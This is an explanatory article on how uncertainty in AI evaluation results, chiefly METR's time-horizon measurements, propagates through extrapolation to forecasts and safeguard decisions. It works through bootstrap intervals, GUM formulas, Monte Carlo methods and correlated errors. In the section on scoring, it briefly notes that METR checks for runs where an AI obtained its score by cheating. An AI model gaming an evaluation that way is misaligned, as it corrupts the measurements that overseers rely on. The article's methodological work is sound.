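# How uncertainty carries from AI test results through extrapolation to predictions and decisions

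## The three models between a test result and a decision

An evaluation of an AI system records which test tasks it passed and failed. The people who commission evaluations mostly want to know other things, such as whether a system could help a novice build a weapon or when AI will be able to do a month of an engineer's work. To answer those questions from the test record, they need a series of models, each of which brings in values that somebody chose or guessed. The uncertainty in those values carries through to the answer, and often nobody reports it. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of AI hiring tools and found that three-quarters of the results came without any estimate of variability.

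### From software tasks to safeguards

METR, a research non-profit, tests how well AI systems carry out software tasks. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a human time, the measured or estimated time a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. The AI succeeds less often on tasks with longer human times, so METR fits a falling curve to its success rate. The AI's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

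A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of measurements, warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean two hours of independent work by the AI. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon also does not mean that the AI has an even chance on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

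Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, provides a worked example. METR (2026), which introduced the 228-task suite, estimated the model's horizon at 320 minutes. It also estimated that the best horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. If that pace holds, the horizon will grow from 320 minutes to 167 hours, a working month, in just under five doublings. That takes 650 days from the release of Opus 4.5, which is September 2027. Suppose a developer has a rule, invented here but of a familiar kind, that it will start work on stronger safeguards if the 167-hour horizon is due within two and a half years (913 days) of the release. The predicted 650 days is within that limit, so the developer starts work.

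Newer systems have longer horizons, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so Opus 4.5 is a better example. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Three models did the work in this example. The measurement model turned passes and failures into a capability estimate, the 320 minutes. The extrapolation model carried that estimate beyond the test, here to a later date; in other cases it carries a test score to performance in real use. The decision model turned the prediction into a choice. Written as one nested function, the chain is

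$$\text{decision} = D\big(E(M(y;\,a);\,b);\,c\big)$$

where $y$ is the table of passes and failures, $M$, $E$ and $D$ are the measurement, extrapolation and decision models, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the values that each needs besides its input. In the example $a$ contains the human times, the shape of the curve and the weight of each task. The doubling time belongs to $b$, and so does the transfer factor, the ratio between performance in real use and performance on the test. The 167 hours and the two and a half years make up $c$; a fuller risk model would put probabilities and costs of harm there.

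Real decision models are often less explicit than the invented rule. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reality Check* that benchmarks help to set minimum performance thresholds but rarely define "adequate" performance for a given policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. A decision based on what testing cannot rule out depends on the upper end of the estimated range, so the width of the range matters as much as its middle, and a range that is too narrow can lead to the wrong choice.

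### Estimates, intervals and what kind of uncertainty they cover

A parameter is a quantity in a model with a true but unknown value, and an estimate is a value computed for it from data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon as a parameter. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that an AI solves a task drawn at random from those in some population with human time $t$. If $p$ falls steadily as $t$ grows, the 50% horizon is the one value $h$ for which $p(h) = 0.5$. METR never observes $p$. It has 228 tasks and a handful of attempts at each, so 320 minutes is an estimate of $h$, and the number would have been different with another draw of tasks.

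A confidence interval shows how different that other number might have been. If one could repeat the whole study many times, a procedure for 95% intervals would produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of the repetitions, provided the model behind it is right. METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap. A program draws a new data set at random from the old one, with replacement, so some tasks appear twice and others drop out, and then refits the curve. It repeats this many times and keeps the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task. For Opus 4.5 the interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or roughly 3 to 12 hours. It ran from under 2 hours to over 20 on METR's previous, smaller suite. In discussing that range, a METR note on the limits of the measure says its author had "no idea" whether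 the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Risk analysts separate random variation from lack of knowledge. The same AI may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. More attempts would give a better estimate of how often this happens, but the variation would remain. Research can reduce the lack of knowledge. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26, but it could in principle pay more people to do the long tasks. Some of the missing knowledge concerns the decision model, and test data can't supply it. For example, a common rule treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The 80% comes from legal precedent, and as Wilson and colleagues point out, no evidence shows that it captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

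Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number in a model whose form is right, such as how many days a doubling takes. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, such as whether the doubling time stays constant. A bootstrap refits the same type of curve to every redrawn data set, so it cannot reveal that the type is wrong. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, the horizons of some AIs moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Structural uncertainty can be larger still in the extrapolation. METR's note on limits cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which a single value controls how far growth outpaces an exponential. Changing that value moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to determine the value.

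### How an assumption goes unstated

A fixed assumption is a value or model form that an analyst treats as exactly known, so it adds nothing to the reported uncertainty. Analysts seldom do this to conceal anything. METR documents its choices unusually well, and most of the examples below come from its publications.

Some fixed assumptions are values copied from earlier work. METR carried over the horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from its old suite instead of testing those models on the new one. Its long-run doubling time of 196 days, for 2019 onwards, depends partly on these values. METR mentions this beside the figure, but people who quote "196 days" leave it out.

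Others are settings in code. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty that made all the curves a little too shallow. The strength of the penalty depended on a constant, which was set to 10. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calls this a mistake and reports that correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

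The choice of curve is harder to call a mistake, since several curves are defensible. In the same note, METR tried eleven alternatives on the next Claude model, Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones produced 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. The published interval is calculated from only one curve, so it doesn't include this variation.

The developer in the example cares about work inside companies, which draws on shared history and often has no clear end point. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with precise instructions. Comparing a test horizon directly with a threshold for real work assumes a transfer factor of 1. This assumption can go unstated because multiplying by 1 doesn't change the result.

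Replacing a fixed assumption with a plausible range usually widens the final range, and the extra width is that assumption's hidden margin. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, measured this margin for METR's assumption that every human task time is exact. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by a modest 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between individuals would have a much larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times, though, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

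The size of a hidden margin depends on the output. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend's growth rate doesn't change, but the date it predicts for the developer does. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days per doubling moves that date by 157 days.

### Intervals that hold only under conditions

An interval computed at one link is conditional on everything the analyst held fixed at that link and upstream. METR's bootstrap varies $y$ and holds $a$ fixed. Extrapolating from the two ends of the horizon interval gives a range of 495 to 769 days for the 167-hour horizon, all within the developer's limit of 913 days, so the decision looks secure. But the range assumes a doubling time of 131 days. With METR's long-run figure of 196 days and the same starting horizon, the answer is 976 days, and the rule no longer calls for safeguards. The choice between a trend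 from 2019 and a trend from 2023 therefore reverses the decision. No interval around the horizon could have shown this, because the measurement model does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress.

An interval can understate even the uncertainty it is meant to cover. METR's old suite gave the November 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 8.5 minutes, with an interval from 4.0 to 16.1. The new suite gave 3.6 minutes, below that interval. Most of the re-estimated models stayed within their old intervals, so one miss is not alarming. But METR's explanation for the changes is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and a bootstrap cannot account for such a shift because it only resamples the tasks already in the suite and treats the population they came from as fixed.

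These conditions are easiest to lose when different teams build the links. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the forecast started from METR's figure of about five hours for Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. A safety plan that uses only the 24 hours omits both Cotra's range and METR's interval around the five hours. This loss matters even if 24 is the best single guess, as Wilson and colleagues illustrate with the 80% hiring rule. If the expected ratio is 85%, just on the fair side, a wider spread around it can raise the probability of an unfair outcome by more than 60% without changing the expected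 ratio. Someone given only the 85% cannot tell whether the spread is narrow or wide.

The standard remedy for this in measurement science is an uncertainty budget. The vocabulary published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it as a statement of a measurement's uncertainty, the components of that uncertainty, and how the analyst calculated and combined them. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008) gives general rules for stating uncertainty. The budget should include the measurement model, the estimate and uncertainty of each quantity in it, and the covariances, which express how far errors in different quantities rise and fall together. A rough start on a budget for the developer's prediction of 650 days, covering all three links, could look like this. The alternatives for the transfer factor and the threshold are illustrative.

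| Link | Input | Value used | Alternative | Days to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Horizon, given the curve and human times | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 769 to 495 |
| Measurement | Human times | Exact | Horizons off by a factor of 2.3 | 493 to 807 |
| Extrapolation | Doubling time, given a trend from 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 532 to 800 |
| Extrapolation | Start of the trend | 2023 | 2019 (196 days) | 976 |
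| Extrapolation | Transfer factor | 1 | 0.5 | 781 |
| Decision | Horizon that triggers safeguards | 167 hours | 40 hours | 380 |

METR publishes intervals for the horizon and for the doubling time. The other four rows are fixed assumptions, and changing just one of them, the start of the trend, can overturn the decision. Values within the two published intervals can also overturn it in combination. A horizon of 170 minutes or a doubling time of 161 days alone keeps the date within the 913-day limit, but together they give 947 days. The probability of that pairing depends on the covariance between the two estimates, which come from many of the same tasks and human completion times.

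## How errors combine along the chain

In the developer's budget, neither published interval could overturn the decision alone, but the two together could. To say how likely that is, an analyst needs a rule for combining errors. An example with rounder numbers keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose the best AI systems are $k$ doublings of the time horizon away from some target, and each doubling takes $d$ months. The time to the target is then

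$$t = d \times k$$

The standard deviation (SD) of a quantity measures how far its possible values typically lie from their mean, and the variance is the SD squared. Let $d$ have a mean of 4 months, close to METR's 131 days, and an SD of 1 month, and let $k$ have a mean of 3 doublings and an SD of 1. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implies an SD of only about half a doubling, but the larger SD for $k$ allows for some doubt about where the target lies. For now, the errors in $d$ and $k$ are independent, meaning that the error in one gives no information about the other. The central estimate of $t$ is 12 months.

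### The first-order formula

Laboratories combine errors with a formula that JCGM (2008) sets out in the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, or GUM. For an output $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with independent inputs, it is

$$\sigma_y^2 \approx \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \sigma_i^2$$

Each derivative is the change in the output per unit change in one input, taken at the best estimates. The formula approximates the model as linear near those estimates, multiplies each input's SD by its derivative, and adds the squares to get the output's variance. In the example, one more month per doubling adds 3 months to $t$, and one more doubling adds 4, so the variance is about $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$ and the SD is about 5 months.

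Because the squares add, the largest term contributes a larger share of the total than it would if the terms themselves were added. Halving the SD of $k$ would cut the SD of $t$ from 5 months to 3.6, while halving the SD of $d$ would cut it only to 4.3.

For a product of two independent quantities the exact variance has one more term, the product of the two variances:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \mu_d^2\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_d^2\sigma_k^2 = 16 + 9 + 1 = 26$$

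Here $\mu$ is a mean. The SD becomes 5.1 months, so the first-order formula underestimated it only slightly. If the target is 14 doublings away instead of 3, the variance is $16 + 196 + 1 = 213$ and the SD is 14.6 months, around a central estimate of 56 months. The doubling time now accounts for 92% of the variance, because an error in it repeats at every doubling. Forecasters should focus on measuring today's horizon more precisely when the target is near, and the trend when it is distant.

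Products are often easier to handle in relative terms. The same first-order formula then reads

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{t}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\sigma_d}{d}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_k}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{9}$$

which gives a relative SD of 42%, or 5 months again. Taking logarithms goes further. Since $\ln t = \ln d + \ln k$ holds exactly, the variances of the logarithms add without any straight-line approximation.

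*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a series of factors to get from a model's benchmark failures to a company's expected annual liability, and offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. If three such factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way (one SD), and their errors are independent, the SD of the product's logarithm is $\sqrt{3}$ times as large as for one factor. The product is then uncertain by a factor of $2^{\sqrt{3}}$, or about 3.3, which is less than the 8 obtained by multiplying the three factors of 2.

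Counting in doublings also puts horizons on a logarithmic scale. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, yet finds that this moves forecast dates by no more than about a year. The example gives a similar delay, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at 4 months each. That is less than one SD for the target 14 doublings away, but it would more than double the wait for the target 3 doublings away.

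### What a fixed input leaves out

The law of total variance shows what happens when an analyst holds one input still. It splits the variance of $t$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(t) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(t \mid k)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[t \mid k]\big)$$

The first part is the variance that remains once $k$ is known, averaged over the possible values of $k$. With $k$ known, the variance of $t$ is $k^2$ times the variance of $d$, and the average of $k^2$ is $9 + 1 = 10$. The second part is the variance of the central estimate of $t$ as $k$ changes. That estimate is $4k$, so its variance is 16. The total is again 26, without approximation. The second part's share of the total is the first-order Sobol index of $k$, a measure from global sensitivity analysis. An analyst who fixes $k$ at 3 leaves out all of the second part and a little of the first, and reports an SD of 3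 months instead of 5.1.

The transfer factor has been fixed at 1 so far, so it has added nothing to either part. JCGM requires the model to contain every quantity that can contribute significantly to the uncertainty of the result, explicitly including correction factors. A transfer factor of one half halves the horizon in real use, so one more doubling is needed. In general, with transfer factor $f$, the number of doublings still needed is $k - \log_2 f$.

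To illustrate uncertainty in $f$, we centre its range on 1, so that real use is as likely to be easier for the AI as harder, and give $\log_2 f$ an SD of 2 doublings. There is then about a two in three chance that $f$ lies between a quarter and 4. This range is wide and purely illustrative; the discussion of deployment covers the evidence on the transfer factor. When only the bounds of a quantity are known, JCGM's rule is to treat every value between them as equally likely. If we know only that real performance lies between a tenth of test performance and ten times it, applying this rule to $\log_2 f$ gives an SD close to 2.

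The variance of the doublings needed rises from 1 to $1 + 4 = 5$, and the variance of $t$ becomes

$$16 \times 5 + 9 \times 1 + 5 \times 1 = 94$$

Treating the transfer factor as uncertain instead of fixed raises the standard deviation from 5.1 to 9.7 months, but the central estimate is still 12 months. If evidence showed that AI systems usually do worse in real use, the central estimate should change too. JCGM advises against leaving a known bias uncorrected and enlarging the uncertainty to cover it.

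### How the wider range changes the decision

Suppose a developer can delay a release to finish its safeguards, at a loss of 2 units. If it releases now and AI reaches the target within 6 months, the resulting harm is a loss of 10 units. If AI takes longer, the safeguards are ready in time and releasing now causes no loss. If $p$ is the probability that AI reaches the target within 6 months, the expected loss from releasing now is $10p$. Delay is better when $10p$ exceeds 2, which means $p$ is above 20%.

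A normal distribution with the right mean and SD gives a quick estimate of $p$. If the transfer factor is fixed, 6 months is 1.18 SDs below the mean of 12, so $p$ is about 12%. The expected loss from releasing is then 1.2, and the developer releases. If the transfer factor has a range, 6 months is only 0.62 SDs below the mean, so $p$ is about 27% and the expected loss rises to 2.7. The developer should then delay, even though the central estimate is still 12 months.

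Some of that 27% comes from negative times. A negative time means that AI systems do better in real use than in the tests, by enough that they have already reached the target. These cases count as arrival within 6 months.

Widening the range while keeping the mean fixed moves the probability of arrival by any given date towards 50%, so it can weaken the case for caution as well as strengthen it. If the safeguards needed 15 months instead of 6, the same widening would lower the probability of arrival before they are ready from 72% to 62%.

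Analysts can also work backwards from the decision. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Quantifying Confidence in Decisions* (Wadekar and Reiter, 2025) proposes judging an error in the data by whether it would change the decision, whatever its size. Wadekar and Reiter used a model that predicts the vote share of a US president's party from income growth. For 2024, the model predicted that the challenger would win. That prediction would have become unclear if true income growth had been 0.88 percentage points higher than recorded. Wadekar and Reiter considered errors of up to about 0.73 points plausible, so they judged the prediction reasonably secure.

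By the same calculation, $p$ would be exactly 20% if the transfer factor's SD were 1.2 doublings, or a factor of about 2.3 either way. The developer therefore only needs to know whether the SD is above or below 1.2, which is easier than establishing whether 2 is the right value.

### Monte Carlo propagation

The formulas above produce a mean and an SD, and the normal curve was an extra assumption. Monte Carlo propagation avoids it by running the whole chain many times with random inputs. JCGM describes the procedure in a supplement to the GUM. For the example it goes as follows:

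1. Choose a probability distribution for each of $d$, $k$ and $\log_2 f$, or a joint distribution for any whose errors are related.
2. Draw one value of each at random.
3. Compute $t = d\,(k - \log_2 f)$ and store it.
4. Repeat the last two steps a large number of times, say a million.
5. Sort the stored values. Their average is the estimate of $t$, their SD is its uncertainty, and the middle 95% of them form an interval. The share at or below 6 months is $p$.

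With normal distributions for the inputs, $p$ is 11% when the transfer factor is fixed and 27% when it has a range. The normal approximation was good enough for this decision.

The choice of distribution in the first step still affects $p$. If $d$ and $k$ keep their means and SDs but follow lognormal distributions, which have no negative values and a longer upper tail, $p$ is 7% instead of 11% with the transfer factor fixed. The decision is the same at either figure, but two forecasters who agree on every mean and SD can still disagree about the probability of an early date if they assume different distribution shapes.

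JCGM suggests that a million draws will often give a 95% interval whose length is correct to one or two significant digits. The simulation's random error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. If a model is too slow to run that many times, JCGM allows 50 or 100 draws. The analyst then calculates only the mean and standard deviation and assumes a normal distribution. Alternatively, the analyst can run the simulation in batches and stop once the results no longer change meaningfully.

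More draws only reduce the simulation's noise. They don't narrow the forecast or show the effect of uncertainty in an input that the analyst held fixed. For example, a million draws with $f = 1$ give a very precise estimate of 11%, but that estimate leaves out any uncertainty about $f$.

In a chain of models, the analyst should pass the individual draws from each model to the next. If the measurement team reports only a mean and an SD, the next team has to guess the shape of the distribution and can't tell how that estimate is related to others from the same data. JCGM's approach removes the need to guess the shape, since the stored outputs of one simulation can serve directly as the input distribution of the next.

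### Where the first-order formula fails

The first-order formula relies on the model being nearly straight over the range the inputs might cover. JCGM gives an example where it fails, from the calibration of a microwave power meter. The lost fraction of the power is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a best estimate of 0 and an SD of 0.005. Both slopes are zero at that estimate, so the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, but the loss actually has a mean and an SD of 50 millionths. The GUM's extra terms for curved models give the right SD, but a normal curve centered on the estimate of zero then produces an interval from −98 to 98 millionths, and the negative half is physically impossible. Monte Carlo propagation gives an interval from 0 to 150 millionths.

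When $x_1$ is 0.05 instead of 0, the first-order SD is 500 millionths and the correct SD is 502 millionths. JCGM warns that someone who checked their software only at such values would find nothing wrong and then use it near zero, where it fails.

Forecasts of AI capability are nonlinear in a similar way. Suppose one forecasts how much the horizon will grow in 12 months, rather than when AI will reach a target. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the growth factor is $2^{12/d}$, which is 8 for a doubling time of 4 months, 16 for 3 months and 5.3 for 5 months. The first-order formula gives 8 plus or minus 4.2, a symmetric range from 3.8 to 12.2 that is too low at both ends. The mean of 16 and 5.3 is 10.6, so a forecaster who puts only the best estimate of $d$ into $2^{12/d}$ gets a growth factor below the expected one.

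Thresholds are a more extreme case. In the release decision, the loss from releasing is 10 for any $t$ up to 6 months and 0 for any later date. At the central estimate of 12 months, both the loss and its slope are 0, so the first-order formula gives a loss of 0 with no uncertainty. It gives this same result for both versions of the transfer factor, even though their expected losses are 1.2 and 2.7. Many AI safety policies similarly use a capability threshold to trigger some measure. For these policies, an analyst has to carry the full distribution up to the threshold before applying the rule.

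Wide inputs cause problems even in a simple product. JCGM lists an SD about as large as the estimate among the situations that call for Monte Carlo propagation. The example with a range for the transfer factor comes close, with an SD of 9.7 months and an estimate of 12. First-order propagation still gets the SD nearly right, at 9.4 months. But 12 plus or minus two SDs runs from about −7 to 31 months, so we learn little more than that AI may have reached the target already or may need more than two years. JCGM recommends using both methods when in doubt and comparing their intervals. The Monte Carlo simulation takes seconds for a chain this short.

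### Errors with a common cause

All of this assumed independent errors. When errors tend to rise and fall together, the first-order formula needs an extra term for each pair of inputs. For $d$ and $k$ it becomes

$$\sigma_t^2 \approx 9 + 16 + 2 \times 3 \times 4 \times \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. With $\rho = 0.5$ the SD rises from 5 months to 6.1, and with $\rho = -0.5$ it falls to 3.6. With $\rho = 1$ the SDs themselves add, $3 + 4 = 7$.

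The errors in $k$ and $d$ are plausibly positively correlated. If the newest model's measured horizon is too long, the target looks closer than it is, which makes $k$ too small, and the recent trend looks too steep, which makes $d$ too small. Both errors make the forecast date earlier. This correlation matters less to the release decision than the transfer factor does. Even with a correlation of 1, the probability of reaching the target within 6 months is 16%, still below the 20% that would justify a delay.

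Correlation adds more uncertainty when many inputs share one source of error. JCGM describes ten resistors that a laboratory calibrates against the same 1,000-ohm standard, which has an SD of 0.1 ohms. Connected in series, they make a 10,000-ohm resistor. If the ten errors were independent, the SD of the total would be 0.32 ohms. But the correct SD is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors, and averaging over more resistors would not reduce that shared error.

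METR's human times serve as that standard, and testing more AI systems will not reveal a systematic error in those times. Any such error affects comparisons between systems less, because the horizons share it and it largely cancels when one is divided by another. METR notes that its error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for single horizons, because the models' performance is correlated.

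JCGM's remedy is to make the shared cause a separate input. In each run of a simulation, the analyst draws one error for the human times and applies it to every horizon. A bootstrap can do much the same for the choice of tasks. Each resampled set of tasks yields both a horizon and a trend, and keeping the two paired preserves their correlation.

The problem takes another form in risk models for AI misuse, because their inputs come largely from experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. In each run of their simulation, they take all of these values from a single expert. Mixing experts within a run would make their disagreement seem much smaller than it is. Suppose one of two experts gives values three times as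 high as the other's for all four factors. If each run uses one expert's values, the two risk estimates differ by a factor of 81, and each turns up in half the runs. If each factor came from an expert picked at random, each of those estimates would turn up in only one run out of 16.

Murray and colleagues also treat shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, as separate inputs that affect several steps. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although more people would probably try an attack that is likely to work. Such a link raises the average risk as well as its spread. For example, if there are equally likely to be 10 or 30 attackers, and the success probability is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the expected number of successes is 0.8 when the two are independent. It rises to 1.0 when the high values always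 occur together, and the low ones do too.

### Multiplying worst cases

A cautious analyst may put a pessimistic value into every link instead of working with distributions. For the developer the bad outcome is an early date, so the analyst would use the 5th percentile of each input, the value with a 5% chance of a lower one. With normal distributions these are 2.4 months per doubling and 1.4 doublings, and their product is 3.2 months. But the chance that $t$ is below 3.2 months is only about 2%, because $t$ usually falls that low only when both inputs are low. The true 5th percentile of $t$ is 4.5 months.

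The gap between the percentile chosen for each input and the percentile of the result grows with the number of inputs. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* calculates this gap for a risk that is the product of independent lognormal inputs. If $n$ inputs are equally uncertain on the log scale and each is set $z$ standard deviations above its median on that scale, the product is $z\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above its own median. Setting four inputs to their 95th percentiles therefore puts the product at its 99.95th percentile, so the actual risk would exceed the estimate in one case in 2,000 instead of the intended one in 20.

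*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* examines this problem in the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The Environmental Protection Agency aims at a reasonable maximum exposure, but according to the article, its guidelines combine cautious assumptions and lead to clean-up requirements that protect health far more than its own criteria for acceptable risk call for. This is a problem even though some people may welcome the extra protection, because nobody chose its level, which depends on how many factors the analyst split the problem into. JCGM likewise warns against confusing the uncertainty of a result with a safety limit.

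Stacking is correct only when all the errors are perfectly correlated, because they then reach their 5th percentiles together, and the product of the percentiles is the percentile of the product. Real chains usually lie somewhere between perfect correlation and independence, so anyone judging how cautious a stacked estimate is needs to know the correlations at least roughly.

Stacking pessimistic values also doesn't protect against a fixed assumption. The developer's pessimistic estimate of 3.2 months is still based on a transfer factor of exactly 1. When that factor varies over its range, there is a 17% chance that AI reaches the target in less than 3.2 months.

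## The curve fitted to the test results

METR's measurement model, the first step from test results to predictions, has only two unknown numbers for each AI system. To estimate them, METR has to make choices about tasks, scoring and curves. Most of these choices made little difference while the best systems were in the middle of the test's range, but they matter more for Claude Opus 4.6, which is close to the top.

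### From test runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR's current suite combines 66 single-step tasks that take people seconds, 157 longer software tasks, and 5 machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. The tasks take people from about one second to 30 hours and fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it.

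METR typically gives each AI eight attempts at a task, or six in more recent tests. Deciding which attempts passed takes some judgement. Many tasks have a clear right answer, but others produce a score, and METR counts an attempt as a pass if its score reaches a threshold that represents human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, which all have a human time of eight hours, the threshold is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. METR also checks for attempts in which the AI got its score by cheating, and human reviewers decide how to rescore them.

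METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI's results. If $t$ is a task's human time, the AI's probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

The two unknowns are $h$, the 50% horizon, and $\beta$, the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read as odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

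$$\frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

At $t = h$ the odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. With a slope of 0.6, a task one tenth as long has odds of $10^{0.6}$, or about 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance.

The fitting program looks for the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. It maximises the log-likelihood

$$\sum_i w_i \big[ S_i \ln p_i + (1 - S_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \big]$$

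where $S_i$ is the share of runs that the AI passed on task $i$, $p_i$ is the curve's probability for that task, and $w_i$ is a weight. The weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 20 tasks therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a single task, instead of 20 times. This is a compromise between treating every task as separate evidence and treating each family as one piece of evidence. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

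To calculate the interval, METR redraws the data using the three-level bootstrap described earlier, then recomputes the weights and repeats the fit for each redrawn data set. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 redraws.

The same two numbers give a horizon for any success rate $q$. Setting $p(t) = q$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$h_q = h \left( \frac{1}{q} - 1 \right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is ¼. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours if its slope is 0.6, and about 2.1 hours if its slope is 0.8. The first case is close to METR's fit for Opus 4.6. This modest change in slope has a larger effect at higher success rates. It would raise the 99% horizon from 20 seconds to over 2 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because they would be so sensitive to choices of method.

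### Failures on easy tasks

Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, looked for the choices that matter most. One was the mistaken penalty in METR's fitting program, which was maximising

$$10 \times \text{log-likelihood} - \beta^2$$

so it preferred small slopes, which make shallow curves. METR has since raised the 10 to 100,000, and the penalty no longer has any practical effect. A 20% reduction, the largest among recent 50% horizons, means that the old value was 25% above the corrected one.

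The penalty flattened the curve, which exaggerated the strongest systems' horizons and reduced the weakest systems'. The curve has to stay near the observed success rates where most of the tasks are, so when it flattens, it pivots around a point in the middle of the data. A strong AI's curve crosses 50% success to the right of that point, among the longest tasks, and flattening moves the crossing further right. For a weak AI, the crossing is to the left of that point and moves further left.

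Kwa and colleagues tested different strengths of penalty in 2025 and found that the trend hardly changed. The best system then had a horizon of under two hours, well inside the range of task lengths. Their test was sound for those data, but it could not show how the penalty would affect a system with a horizon near the edge of that range.

Even without the penalty, easy tasks can flatten the curve. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve allows for very few such failures. When the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. The program can reduce that drop by fitting a shallower slope, which gives short tasks a lower chance of success.

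Barry tested how much this matters by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. By the formula above, the slope rose from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9. The new curve is higher than the old one until they cross at between five and six hours, where both give a success rate slightly above 60%, and it is lower for longer tasks.

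This happens because the long tasks constrain the curve too weakly. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours, and a curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 still gives a 37% chance of success at 30 hours. The data therefore include no task length at which Opus 4.6 fails nearly everything, so results on tasks of a few minutes help determine where the curve crosses 50%, even though that point is at 12 hours. Barry found no comparable drop for any other system.

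### Other curves for the same data

Most of the eleven alternatives that Barry fitted are meant to make the estimate depend less on easy tasks. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, which allows for an occasional failure on a trivial task. Another replaces the logistic curve with one that approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Others minimise squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, which limits the influence of any single failure. Four use no formula and instead smooth the observed success rates. The simplest of these averages the success rates over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

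For Opus 4.6, the reasonable versions of the curve give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of 2. Across recent systems, these versions mostly give a lower 50% horizon than METR's curve, by up to 35%, and a higher 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Including them would therefore shift the centre of the estimate as well as widen the range.

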